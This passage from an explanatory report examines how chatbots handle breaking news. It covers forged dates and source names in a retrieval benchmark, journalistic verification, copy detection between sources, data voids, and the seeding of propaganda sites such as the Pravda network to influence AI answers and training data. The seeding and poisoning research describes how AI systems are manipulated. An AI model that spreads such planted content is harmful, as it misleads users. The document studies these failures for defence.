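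The 27.8-point loss is striking because the altered pages had absurd addresses, such as totally-real-news.info. Most human readers would have rejected those pages at once. The addresses did help the model somewhat, since its score fell another nine points when they were hidden.

### Dates and source names as cues

The researchers then swapped the labels on documents without changing the text. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the source names of the correct and altered pages lowered it by 23.6 points. They conclude that models rely heavily on these labels, rather than on content, to decide which evidence to trust.

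That description is fair, but the prompt contributed to the result. Its instructions were to find the latest value that still held, "using the document dates to order them", so a model that followed a forged date was doing as instructed. It is also reasonable to trust a known newspaper over totally-real-news.info, as careful readers do.

The main weakness of a page's date is that anyone can change it, and many websites do so automatically. Clues to timing in the text are often less likely to be wrong by accident. "The council elected Novak last night. She takes office on 1 May" shows that the report was written the day after the election and before 1 May, even if the page's date is missing or false. A model that looked for such clues would be harder to mislead with an old story under a new date.

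Those clues don't help with a competent fabrication, where the text itself is false. In the hardest condition, the model could face five fabricated pages with no source names, perhaps all giving the same wrong answer, so counting the pages that agree could favor the fabrication. A person might not do much better. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could identify the right answer to each despite the distractors, but Hu and colleagues accept that some of the other questions may have no identifiable answer. Part of the 36.8-point loss may therefore come from unanswerable questions rather than poor reasoning.

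### Which remedies helped

Filtering was the most useful remedy. The model lists the documents worth keeping, leaving out any that are irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy, and then answers from the rest. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 14.5 points with altered pages and visible sources, and by about nine points with the sources hidden. Qwen3.8-27B gained 15.9 and 8.4 points in the same two conditions. GLM-4.7-Flash's published result for the same test is 19.8% in one table and 41.4% in another, so it isn't clear whether filtering helped or hurt.

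Asking a model to check a single passage mostly backfired in FutureBench, as the previous section described. The check works better here, perhaps because the model has other documents to compare. But when the mixture contained no altered pages, filtering lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by two to three points, presumably because the model sometimes discarded pages it needed.

Two other methods helped little. One ranks the documents by a score for relevance and date and gives the model the top ten. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with this method in every condition, probably because a republished page scores well on both relevance and date. The other method has the model extract a candidate answer and its evidence from every document before comparing them. This lowered the same model's accuracy from 43.1% to 35.4% when the pages were altered and the sources were visible.

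Walters and colleagues tried a simpler method, repeating the whole question each time a model opened a page in case it had lost track of the task. This corrected 41 of 157 failures on one task, which was to find the outdated line in a list of facts.

A practical measure, which none of these studies tested, is to make the system date both the event and the page in its answer. "Birch, according to a page dated 12 May" looks current. To add when Birch took office, the system must go back to the March report, which states that the appointment was temporary.

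### The first hours of an event

TREK's 144 questions are all in English and cover facts that typically change over days or weeks. Hu and colleagues left out facts that change by the minute because they think these need specialized tools rather than web search. The experiments cost about $700, the limit of their budget.

Every TREK question has a reference page that contained the right answer, at least when the answer key was made, but there may be no such page yet for breaking news that is still unsettled. TREK also gives its documents a date but no time of day, so the first posts about explosions during the Maduro raid and the later reports of a confirmed capture would all have been labelled "3 January".

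The rule that a later report replaces an earlier one is also less reliable at that stage. When the council elects Novak, the later report is right because the facts have changed. But if one outlet reports 20 deaths at noon and another reports 12 at one o'clock, the later figure may be a correction or may come from a reporter with older information. News sites also rewrite a story several times at the same address, so a search may return only the last version, with no sign of what it replaced.

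The Chinese test does include facts that change within a day, but its answers come from websites that its makers chose in advance as authoritative, such as a museum's own exhibition list, which nobody disputes. None of these tests can show whether a model would do better or worse on breaking news than on TREK. It might do better because few outdated pages exist yet, or worse because the reports' dates no longer show their order.

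## Independent confirmation and how journalists verify early reports

When the dates on early reports don't show which one to believe, journalists look at where each report came from. In 2006 the governor of West Virginia, Joe Manchin, told reporters that rescuers had saved 12 of the 13 miners trapped in the Sago mine. In fact 12 had died. In *Verification Fundamentals*, a chapter of a handbook for reporters and aid workers, Buttry explains that Manchin was relying on second- and third-hand accounts and that nobody challenged him on how he knew. A chatbot that searched the web that night would probably have found many outlets quoting the governor's false claim.

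### From first report to publication

A reporter who sees a claim on social media or another outlet's site first tries to find where it began. Wardle, in *Verifying User-Generated Content*, describes 13 YouTube videos that the US Senate Intelligence Committee used to look for evidence about the 2013 chemical attack on East Ghouta in Syria. Several came from a channel that regularly republishes other people's footage, so the channel's name did not show who had filmed them. Félim McMahon of Storyful, a company that checks social media for newsrooms, tracked down the originals.

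When reporters reach the original source of a claim, they ask "How do you know that?", a question nobody asked Manchin. A police officer who announces a death may have seen the body, heard about it on the radio or read it online. Buttry credits the newsroom coach Rosalie Stemer with a follow-up question, "How else do you know that?" The answer may lead to a document, a photograph or the name of another witness. Editors ask their reporters the same two questions.

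Journalists then look for a second source. PBS, the American public broadcaster, generally wants at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before it distributes breaking news. Reuters' *Standards & Values* is more flexible. It prefers two sources to one, but also requires journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. In exceptional cases, Reuters will publish on the word of one anonymous source who is trusted and has direct knowledge, after a special approval procedure. One firsthand source can therefore count for more than two secondhand ones. Reuters also tells its journalists to try to disprove their own stories, which is useful because reporters who call only people likely to agree will usually get a confirmation.

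For a photograph or video, Wardle lists four things to establish: whether it is the original, who uploaded it, when it was made and where. Reverse image search finds earlier copies. Maps and street-level photographs help identify the place, and weather records help confirm the day. The best check is to reach the person who filmed it and ask where they stood, what they could see and what camera they used. People who did not film the footage often admit it when asked directly. Journalists can do all this and still neglect to check the claim itself. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information* gives the example of a 2016 headline saying the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. A journalist could spend hours investigating who ran the website and when the article appeared, but should first check whether the Pope had endorsed anyone.

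Journalists then have to show their evidence in the published story. AP attributes any disputable fact that its own staff did not witness, gather or confirm, and puts the attribution in the same sentence. Reuters asks journalists to be explicit about what they don't know. According to Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, presenters on the US radio network NPR repeatedly reminded listeners during the July 2011 attacks in Norway that much was still unknown, and explained what was new whenever the information changed. However, Wardle cites studies which found that staff at the BBC and Al Jazeera Arabic checked amateur footage but rarely shared the results with the audience.

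Reuters also promises to correct errors promptly and openly. Chatbots generally have no equivalent, so someone who got a wrong answer at noon isn't told when the same question gets a different answer at two o'clock.

### The photographs of Maduro

The first widely shared fake photograph of Maduro's capture showed two US Drug Enforcement Administration agents holding him, with a small aircraft behind them. Text like a television news ticker ran along the bottom, as if somebody had photographed a screen. EBU Spotlight therefore had only a copy, and a picture of a screen is harder for detection software to analyze.

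Its checkers found a clearer version and ran it through SynthID, Google's tool for detecting the invisible watermark its image generators add. The tool found the watermark only in small areas. EBU Spotlight suggests that editing had weakened it, because somebody had added grain and a date stamp, perhaps to make the picture look authentic. The stamp is therefore not evidence of the picture's date.

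A watermark is better evidence than a detector's estimate of likelihood based on visual oddities. But an image without a watermark could still have come from another company's software. A watermark shows only that Google's software made or altered the image, so it might also appear on a real photograph that somebody had sharpened or retouched. The checkers therefore needed more evidence to establish that the scene was invented.

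PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, provides independent confirmation for what appears to be the same picture. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, traced the image to an X user named Ian Weber, who wrote on 5 January that he had created it with AI. People sometimes take credit for viral pictures they didn't make, so Weber's post alone would be weak evidence, but together with the watermark it is convincing.

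A second set of pictures, from an Instagram slideshow, was easier to check because SynthID found watermarks over large parts of every one. The uploader advertised training in AI on their profile.

EBU Spotlight also compared the fakes with the photograph that Trump later posted, in which Maduro wears a grey tracksuit aboard the USS Iwo Jima. The clothes didn't match, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prisoner can change clothes and news outlets later published real pictures of Maduro in a light blue jacket. PolitiFact adds that the agents in authentic images were not wearing fatigues, which is also suggestive but not decisive.

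None of those authentic images existed when the first fake began to spread. A chatbot asked about the image that morning could have replied that the White House had confirmed the capture but released no photograph, and that nobody had identified who took this one. AP tells its journalists not to use such material if they have any doubt about its authenticity.

### What makes two sources independent

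*Independent sources* are sources whose reports do not derive from one another or from a common origin. The computer science paper *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) similarly defines two sources as dependent if they take the same part of their data, directly or through others, from a common source, which may be one of the two. Two newspapers that print the same news agency dispatch are dependent for that story, even if neither editor has seen the other paper, but they may be independent on other stories.

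A definition in terms of probability is more exact for weighing evidence. Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one outlet reported it does not change the chance that the other did. This has to hold both when the claim is true and when it is false. The false case matters more in practice, because outlets that tend to make the same mistakes can't correct one another.

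Suppose the prior odds of a startling claim are 1 to 20, or about 5%, and a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four for each independent report. After five of them the odds are

(1/20) × 4⁵ = 51.2,

which is a probability of about 98%. Now suppose four of the five outlets simply copied the first. Their reports would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so each multiplies the odds by one. The odds are then 4/20, and the probability is about 17%. A search shows five headlines in both cases.

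Most coverage falls between the two. Suppose each later outlet has a 50% chance of repeating the story unchecked and otherwise makes its own inquiries. Those inquiries lead to a report 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A later report then has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and a 60% chance if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so each one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5. The table gives the probability that the claim is true under each assumption.

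| Reports | All independent | Half the later outlets copy | All later outlets copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 44% | 23% | 17% |
| 3 | 76% | 31% | 17% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | over 99% | 88% | 17% |

This claim is still more likely false than true after two independent reports. The two-source rule works well when a claim was fairly likely to begin with or when the sources are much better than these. If a well-placed witness is 100 times as likely to report the claim when it is true as when it is false, one report from that witness raises the probability to 83%.

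Sources can also be dependent without copying one another. In 1996 Buttry interviewed all 12 members of a girls' basketball team that had won the Iowa state championship 25 years earlier, along with the star and the coach of the team they beat. They all said, often vividly, that a very small player had turned the game by drawing several fouls from the opposing star. A video of the game showed only one such foul. All 14 had been present, but a legend had since developed and shaped what they remembered. The video was independent of their accounts because it was recorded before the legend developed.

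Counting social media posts is a worse way to confirm a report than counting outlets. *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (2015) collects figures from earlier research on the ratio of tweets supporting a false rumor to tweets debunking it. The ratio was about 1 to 1 after the 2010 earthquake in Chile, but 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1 for three other false rumors. The size of the majority therefore didn't indicate whether a rumor was true.

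### Finding copies by their mistakes

Outlets don't always disclose that they copied a report. Dong and colleagues developed a way to detect copying from the data alone. They illustrate it with five sources that list where five computer scientists work, of which only Source 1 is right about all five.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
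| Source 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Source 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| Source 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy because Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3. The errors they share are a clue to the copying, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often reach the right answer independently, but they will seldom reach the same wrong answer by chance.

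The calculation uses three quantities. Let *ε* be the chance that a value is wrong when a source finds it independently, *n* the number of possible wrong values, and *c* the chance that a copier copied any given value. Rearranged as odds, Dong and colleagues' formula starts from the prior odds that one source copies the other and multiplies them by

- (1 − *ε* + *cε*) / (1 − *ε*) for each true value they share,
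- (*cn* + *ε* − *cε*) / *ε* for each false value they share,
- 1 − *c* for each item on which they differ.

Suppose that sources have an error rate of 20%, that each item has 50 possible wrong values, and that a dependent source has an 80% chance of copying any given value. Each true value that two sources share then multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2. Each shared false value multiplies those odds by about 200, and each difference multiplies them by 0.2. The starting probability that any two sources are dependent is 20%. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ on two, which lowers the probability to under 2%. Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones, which raises the odds to almost 3 million to 1.

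*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) compares two pairs of sources, with each pair agreeing on four values. The probability that the sources are independent is 79% for the pair whose shared values are all true, but 0.004% for the pair whose shared values include a false one.

The formula depends on which values are false, which is what the checker is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues' program therefore starts with a guess at the true values, estimates who copied from whom, gives copied votes less weight, and uses the new totals to guess again, repeating these steps until the answers settle. A copier keeps a fraction of its vote, because it may have checked some values or added its own. In the example, ignoring Sources 4 and 5 corrects the answers for Dewitt and Halevy and leaves a three-way tie for Carey. The program breaks the tie by giving more weight to Source 1, which has been right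 most often. Without the test for copying, weighting by accuracy would have made the results worse, since Sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority most often and would look the most accurate.

The figure of 3 million to 1 should not be taken literally, because it assumes that all 50 wrong values are equally likely, and real mistakes cluster. Dewitt, Carey and Halevy had earlier worked at the places that Sources 3, 4 and 5 list for them, so an independent source that was merely out of date would have made the same three errors. Dong and colleagues offer an extension for unevenly distributed errors. Similarly, in news reports, a shared outdated fact is much weaker evidence of copying than a shared oddity, such as the same misspelled name.

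Websites commonly copy data from one another. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found two groups of sites that may have copied from one another among its stock-market sources and five among its flight-information sources. Removing the copies made the majority answer more accurate, especially for flights, where more of the copied sites were inaccurate.

The method works less well for breaking news because it needs many facts from each pair of sources, and a new story supplies only a few. Dong and colleagues designed it for information that rarely changes, such as the author of a book. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that sources can be related in more complicated ways than direct copying, for instance when several copy from the same place or one copies from a source that itself copied. Dong and colleagues report that their program stayed accurate in simulations that included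 both. Someone who plants a story on many sites can also vary the details to hide the connection.

An outlet's sourcing habits carry over from one story to the next. If a site has reprinted a particular agency's copy every day for a year, a checker can reasonably assume that it has done so again. A wrong age or an unusual phrase that appears in every version also suggests copying. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention two news stories that such checks might have caught: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines that began with an old article about the first.

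### Two sources for a death that had not happened

On 8 January 2011 a gunman shot Representative Gabrielle Giffords in the head in Tucson, Arizona. NPR announced in its 2:01 p.m. Eastern newscast that she had died, but she was in surgery and survived.

NPR had two sources for its erroneous report of Giffords' death. In *Editor's Note*, NPR's apology, Meyer (2011) says that both were government sources and that one was in the Pima County Sheriff's Department. According to Adweek, the news director of a Phoenix radio station heard from the sheriff's department, and an NPR correspondent heard from a congressional source. Two journalists had thus spoken to two people in different institutions. Broadcasting & Cable's *NPR Explains Erroneous Report of Giffords' Death* notes that two confirmations are generally the standard.

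Alicia Shepard, NPR's ombudsman at the time, told Poynter (2011) that both sources were repeating rumors and that NPR had failed to ask either one, "How do you know that?" It is unclear whether they had heard the same rumor. If they had, NPR effectively had only one source, and even if they hadn't, neither source was reliable.

Other outlets quickly followed. At 2:18 p.m. Fox News said that NPR and one of Fox's own sources reported the death. CNN broadcast NPR's report and soon added that it had confirmed the death itself, according to 6abc. Poynter (2012) also lists Reuters, CBS, the Huffington Post and the New York Times website. The Tucson television station KVOA reported the death too, and its general manager later explained that NPR, Fox and CNN had already done so. Poynter's statement that no local outlet reported her dead is therefore wrong. CNN's confirmation would have looked like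 independent evidence to viewers, but she had not died, so whoever confirmed it was also mistaken and may well have been repeating NPR's report.

Better evidence was available within minutes. A friend of the Giffords family, who was outside the operating room with Giffords's mother, phoned Ted Robbins, an NPR correspondent in Tucson, and begged NPR to stop reporting that Giffords was dead. MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011) recounts that Robbins called NPR at once and was told it was sticking to the story because it had two sources. Meyer writes that corrections went out within minutes, though Fox was still citing NPR 17 minutes after the newscast.

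A calculation shows how badly NPR weighed the call. Suppose someone with such a wound had a 50% chance of having died, and generously treat the two officials as independent sources, each four times as likely to report a death if it had happened as if it had not. The odds of death are then 16 to 1. If the friend was 100 times as likely to say "She is in surgery" when it was true as when she had died, the odds fall to 16 to 100, or a probability of about 14%. The friend was in a better position to know, so that one account outweighs both officials' reports. Scott Simon, an NPR presenter who also received a call, similarly said that two sources "not in a position to know something" are not reliable.

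According to Poynter, NPR's later ethics handbook requires its journalists to contact the family or hospital officials with direct knowledge before reporting a death. NPR had not waited to hear from either. In the handbook, NPR also regrets not properly involving senior editors, because consulting them would have slowed the reporting. AP held back, and later gave an award and $500 to the two reporters who had doubted NPR's report.

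NPR tightened its rules after the Giffords error but still misidentified the gunman in the December 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, according to a review of its coverage published by WUSF (2012). Citing law enforcement sources, NPR named Ryan Lanza, but the killer was his brother Adam. Police have direct knowledge of a crime scene, but several officers can pass on the same early misidentification, so a second officer's confirmation would have added little. Somebody who knew the brothers could have corrected the error.

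### How long rumors stay open

The false report about Giffords was unusually easy to settle because someone outside the operating room knew the truth and had a reporter's phone number. Most false rumors last longer. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga and colleagues (2015) examined 330 Twitter conversations about rumors from nine news events, including shootings and a plane crash. True rumors typically took about two hours to resolve, and false ones about 14 hours. Before a rumor was resolved, users tended to support it whether it was true or false.

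A likely reason for the difference is that real events produce their own confirmation. If police have arrested a suspect, they will usually announce it. If they haven't arrested anyone, they may not know about the rumor, or may decline to comment on an investigation. Someone then has to establish that nothing happened, which takes longer.

So a claim still unconfirmed after several hours deserves less confidence than it did at first, at least if an official would normally have confirmed it by then. But the two figures don't justify a fixed waiting period, because they cover only rumors that somebody eventually settled, and some are never settled. They also come from Twitter a decade ago, before chatbots could answer questions about a rumor while it was still spreading.

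### What an AI system can check

Many verification steps involve searching and comparing text or images, which an AI system can do faster than a person, but others depend on access to people.

| Step | What an AI system can do | What needs a person or special access |
|---|---|---|
| Find the origin | Follow links and credits, find earlier copies, compare wording | Get an outlet that credits nobody to reveal where its story came from |
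| Ask how the source knows | Find what the published text says about the source's knowledge | Question a witness, or judge a confidential source |
| Find a second source | Search and translate reports in other languages, group them by origin | Persuade someone to talk who has not yet done so |
| Check an image | Look for older copies and watermarks, match landmarks and weather | Get the original file and an account from the photographer |
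| Publish and correct | Attribute each claim, date it and list what is unknown | Decide whether to publish, and answer for the result |

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users posted a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 as proof that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Britain's Telegraph and Australia's News.com.au carried the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, Talbot and Olson (2025) asked 11 chatbots about it for *AI False Claims Monitor*, a report by the ratings company NewsGuard, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X cited "multiple credible reports", but those reports rested on the same misread flight data, so they did not independently confirm the claim.

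NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers in Flightradar24's records and found that none of the flights had entered Iranian airspace. It emailed Flightradar24, whose communications director confirmed this, and cited a denial on the website of Cargolux, the Luxembourg airline that operated the flights. Talbot and Olson conclude that AI fails here because it cannot contact an airline or a tracking company, but that explains only part of the failure. The flight records and the airline's denial were both online, so a chatbot with access to them could have rejected the story without contacting anyone. The chatbots failed mainly because they relied on the news reports and did not check the flight records.

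An AI agent with an email account could also have written to Flightradar24. It would then have to judge whether the reply was genuine, and Reuters warns its own staff to consider whether they are communicating with an impostor. Confidential sources are harder to check. They talk because a news organization promises to protect them, and at Reuters a supervisor can ask the reporter who they are. An AI system that sees only the finished article can't tell whether "a source close to the talks" is a minister or a driver. It has to rely on the outlet's record, which is a reason for caution but not for ignoring the report.

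AI tools can help newsrooms verify material when they carry out a narrow check. PolitiFact gave the fake Maduro photograph to Gemini, which found the SynthID watermark. That worked because Gemini could look for a signal that Google had put there. Asking a chatbot whether a photograph "looks real" would be much less reliable. Wardle's advice that newsrooms need both tools and the human eye, because neither can verify amateur footage with complete certainty, predates generative AI but still seems right.

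### What a good answer contains

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC have turned newsroom standards into criteria for chatbots. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, draw on a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. They identify four components of a good answer:

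1. *Accuracy.* Names, numbers, dates and quotations are right, and the answer represents its sources faithfully.
2. *Context.* The answer includes what the user needs to understand the issue, and conveys how certain each statement is.
3. *Opinion and fact.* The answer says whose opinion it is giving, and does not present an opinion as a fact.
4. *Sourcing.* Key claims have sources that are relevant, support the claim and are easy to open.

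Several of the failures they collected involve sourcing. When asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had disputed it. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" when it cited articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies. A user who found the same agency text on another site would think two newsrooms agreed. Gemini cited another of its own answers as the source for a claim about Greenland.

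A long list of links can be misleading too. When asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity attached 19 web addresses but referred to only three of them in its answer. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited three sources, but two were from the Kremlin and one was from a Russian embassy, so they count as a single source for the purpose of confirmation.

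The toolkit also gives an example of an argument from silence. Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Yezza and colleagues classify this as a failure of logic.

The criteria cover whether sources are relevant, accessible and correctly described, but not whether they are independent of one another. At 2:20 p.m. on the day of the Tucson shooting, an answer could have linked to NPR, Fox and CNN, quoted all three accurately and met most of the sourcing criteria while wrongly telling the user that Giffords was dead. An overseer should therefore also ask the system to group its sources by origin and explain how each original source got its information. A good answer at that time would have been that several networks were reporting her death, that the reports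 appeared to begin with NPR, that NPR had not named its sources, and that neither the hospital nor the family had confirmed the death.

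## Missing coverage and planted reports

Grouping reports by origin helps only if at least one of them is reliable, and on some topics none is. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes search terms for which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A *data void* is a topic with so little reliable text that poor sources fill the search results.

Most voids do little harm because hardly anyone searches for the topic. Few people had looked up Sutherland Springs, a small community in Texas, until November 2017, when a gunman opened fire in its Baptist church. People then searched for the name, and search engines had almost nothing to return. Twitter and Reddit users set out to link the town, and soon the gunman, to the left-wing activists known as Antifa. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results, and journalists were asking whether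 Antifa was involved. Newsweek reported in a headline that far-right media were blaming Antifa, but the search page cut off the end, so the headline appeared to state as fact that Antifa was responsible.

New events create voids because people ask about them before reliable pages exist. A careful reporter may need a day to establish a gunman's motive, but someone can invent one in a few minutes. This kind of void usually closes as reliable coverage appears.

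A data void can last much longer when the event is invented, just as false rumors take longer to settle than true ones. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that the name had previously been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. Denmark's military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story as fact. This is unsurprising, since models usually accept even a single false passage about an event they have no memory of.

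Chatbots also make voids harder to notice. A person can see when search results contain only a few blogs and fringe forums, but a chatbot may turn the same sources into a confident paragraph.

### Seeding the web

*Seeding* means publishing text in the hope that AI systems will pick it up and repeat it. Researchers often call this "LLM grooming". An AI system can retrieve the text, or a later model can be trained on it.

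Only retrieval can give a model a false report about an event after its cutoff, though older propaganda in its training data might make a new story seem more plausible. A developer can block a website from search results immediately, but *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), argues that the only way to remove false content from a trained model is to retrain it.

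The Hansen story involved both a gap in coverage and a deliberately planted falsehood. Researchers disagree about which matters more when chatbots repeat propaganda, and the answer affects whether developers should focus on blocking hostile websites or finding better sources.

### One-third or one-twentieth?

The evidence for seeding comes largely from the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was deliberately targeting AI systems rather than human readers.

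The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His claim is weaker evidence, because propagandists have an interest in exaggerating their influence.

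Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion that October in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They found that only 5% of chatbot answers supported Kremlin-linked disinformation and attributed these to gaps in reliable coverage rather than successful seeding. The table compares the two tests.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
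|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The shares of answers that linked to Pravda differ much less than the shares that repeated a claim. This suggests that most of the gap between 34% and 5% came from the questions, the choice of chatbots and the scoring, rather than from how often the chatbots found Pravda's pages.

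NewsGuard used three kinds of prompts. One was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one imitated a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Answers to the third kind help show whether a propagandist can misuse a chatbot, but not what happens when an ordinary user asks about the news. Alyukov and colleagues object to the use of these prompts and to NewsGuard's failure to publish all its prompts. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims against a chatbot even when it had flagged them as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that classified a claim as misinformation counted as a debunk, so this criticism seems fair only for answers with weaker caveats.

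The 5% figure rests on only 13 prompts, and repeating them added little information because three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, which had appeared the month before, so developers may already have corrected some of the answers. The scoring was also lenient in one respect, because an answer that neither confirmed nor denied the claim counted as a success.

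### What the Pravda links can show

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful seeding would produce Pravda links in answers to many kinds of questions. But all 34 answers with such links came from the ten prompts about obscure claims, such as detailed stories about biological laboratories, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

This is good evidence that reliable coverage protects chatbots, but it doesn't rule out seeding. A planted page is most likely to succeed where it has little competition, so a successful campaign could produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues argue against this because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics. Their argument is not convincing, because a network that publishes about 10,000 articles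 a day can fill many voids without targeting them.

Missing sources also don't clearly explain most of the false answers in the study. Only four of the 21 answers that supported disinformation used Pravda links as support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers doubt that the chatbots invented their answers, because several made the same mistakes on the same prompts. Those shared mistakes could come from other unreliable websites or from a tendency to accept the premise of a question.

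Sadeghi's essay appeared four months before the Harvard study, but it addresses the main point. Sadeghi treats voids and seeding as parts of the same process, in which propagandists fill gaps that reliable outlets have left. NewsGuard's co-chief executive had also blamed missing coverage, in a commentary called *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the campaigns make much difference, and less about how false answers arise.

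Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other propaganda sites. Sadeghi blames this on the same stories having saturated the web. A lack of reliable coverage would explain the result equally well, since blocking one group of websites doesn't supply the missing reports.

### Later evidence on seeding

Later studies have found plenty of Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers, but not much of it from Pravda. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. About 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. The share citing such sources was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Maristany de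 las Casas says limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether large-scale grooming is taking place.

Ordinary state media may influence AI answers without any plan to do so. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that AI training favors outlets that publish a lot, reach the whole world and are easy to access, such as large state broadcasters. State media's effect on answers in a country's own language may also be unplanned. A 2026 study in Nature, as quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, describes that influence so far as "indirect and unintentional".

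The best evidence on training comes from DFRLab, which found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the Common Crawl web archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny fraction of the archive's billions of pages, and developers filter its contents before training. DFRLab could not check whether a model had learned the articles, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of them existed.

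The same model did reproduce an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, so propaganda can get through the filters. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. DFRLab's claim that training data "has already been compromised" is fair for some propaganda, but the lab's evidence doesn't show that Pravda has changed any model's answers.

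Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval more directly in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented harmless false claims on 56 topics with little or no coverage and published one page about each. Three AI systems used material from or linked to those pages in 31% of their answers to related questions. The systems included a warning with only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. Skeptical questions produced slightly fewer failures, but the researchers found no evidence of a large effect.

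Seeding can therefore work without millions of articles if little else has been written on the topic. But the researchers chose the questions to match their pages, so the 31% does not measure how often users meet planted material. They also tried one claim connected with a heavily covered news story, and its page appeared in only 11% of answers. That is a single case, but it fits the pattern in the Harvard study. On present evidence, missing coverage better predicts where a chatbot will fail, and seeding helps determine which false story it repeats there.

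### Chatbots against search engines

Search engines have the same voids, so a chatbot's failures are more informative when compared with what a search would have returned. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a July 2026 test that made this comparison. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

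NPR checked whether each answer began by correcting the claim, analyzed it accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It counted an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

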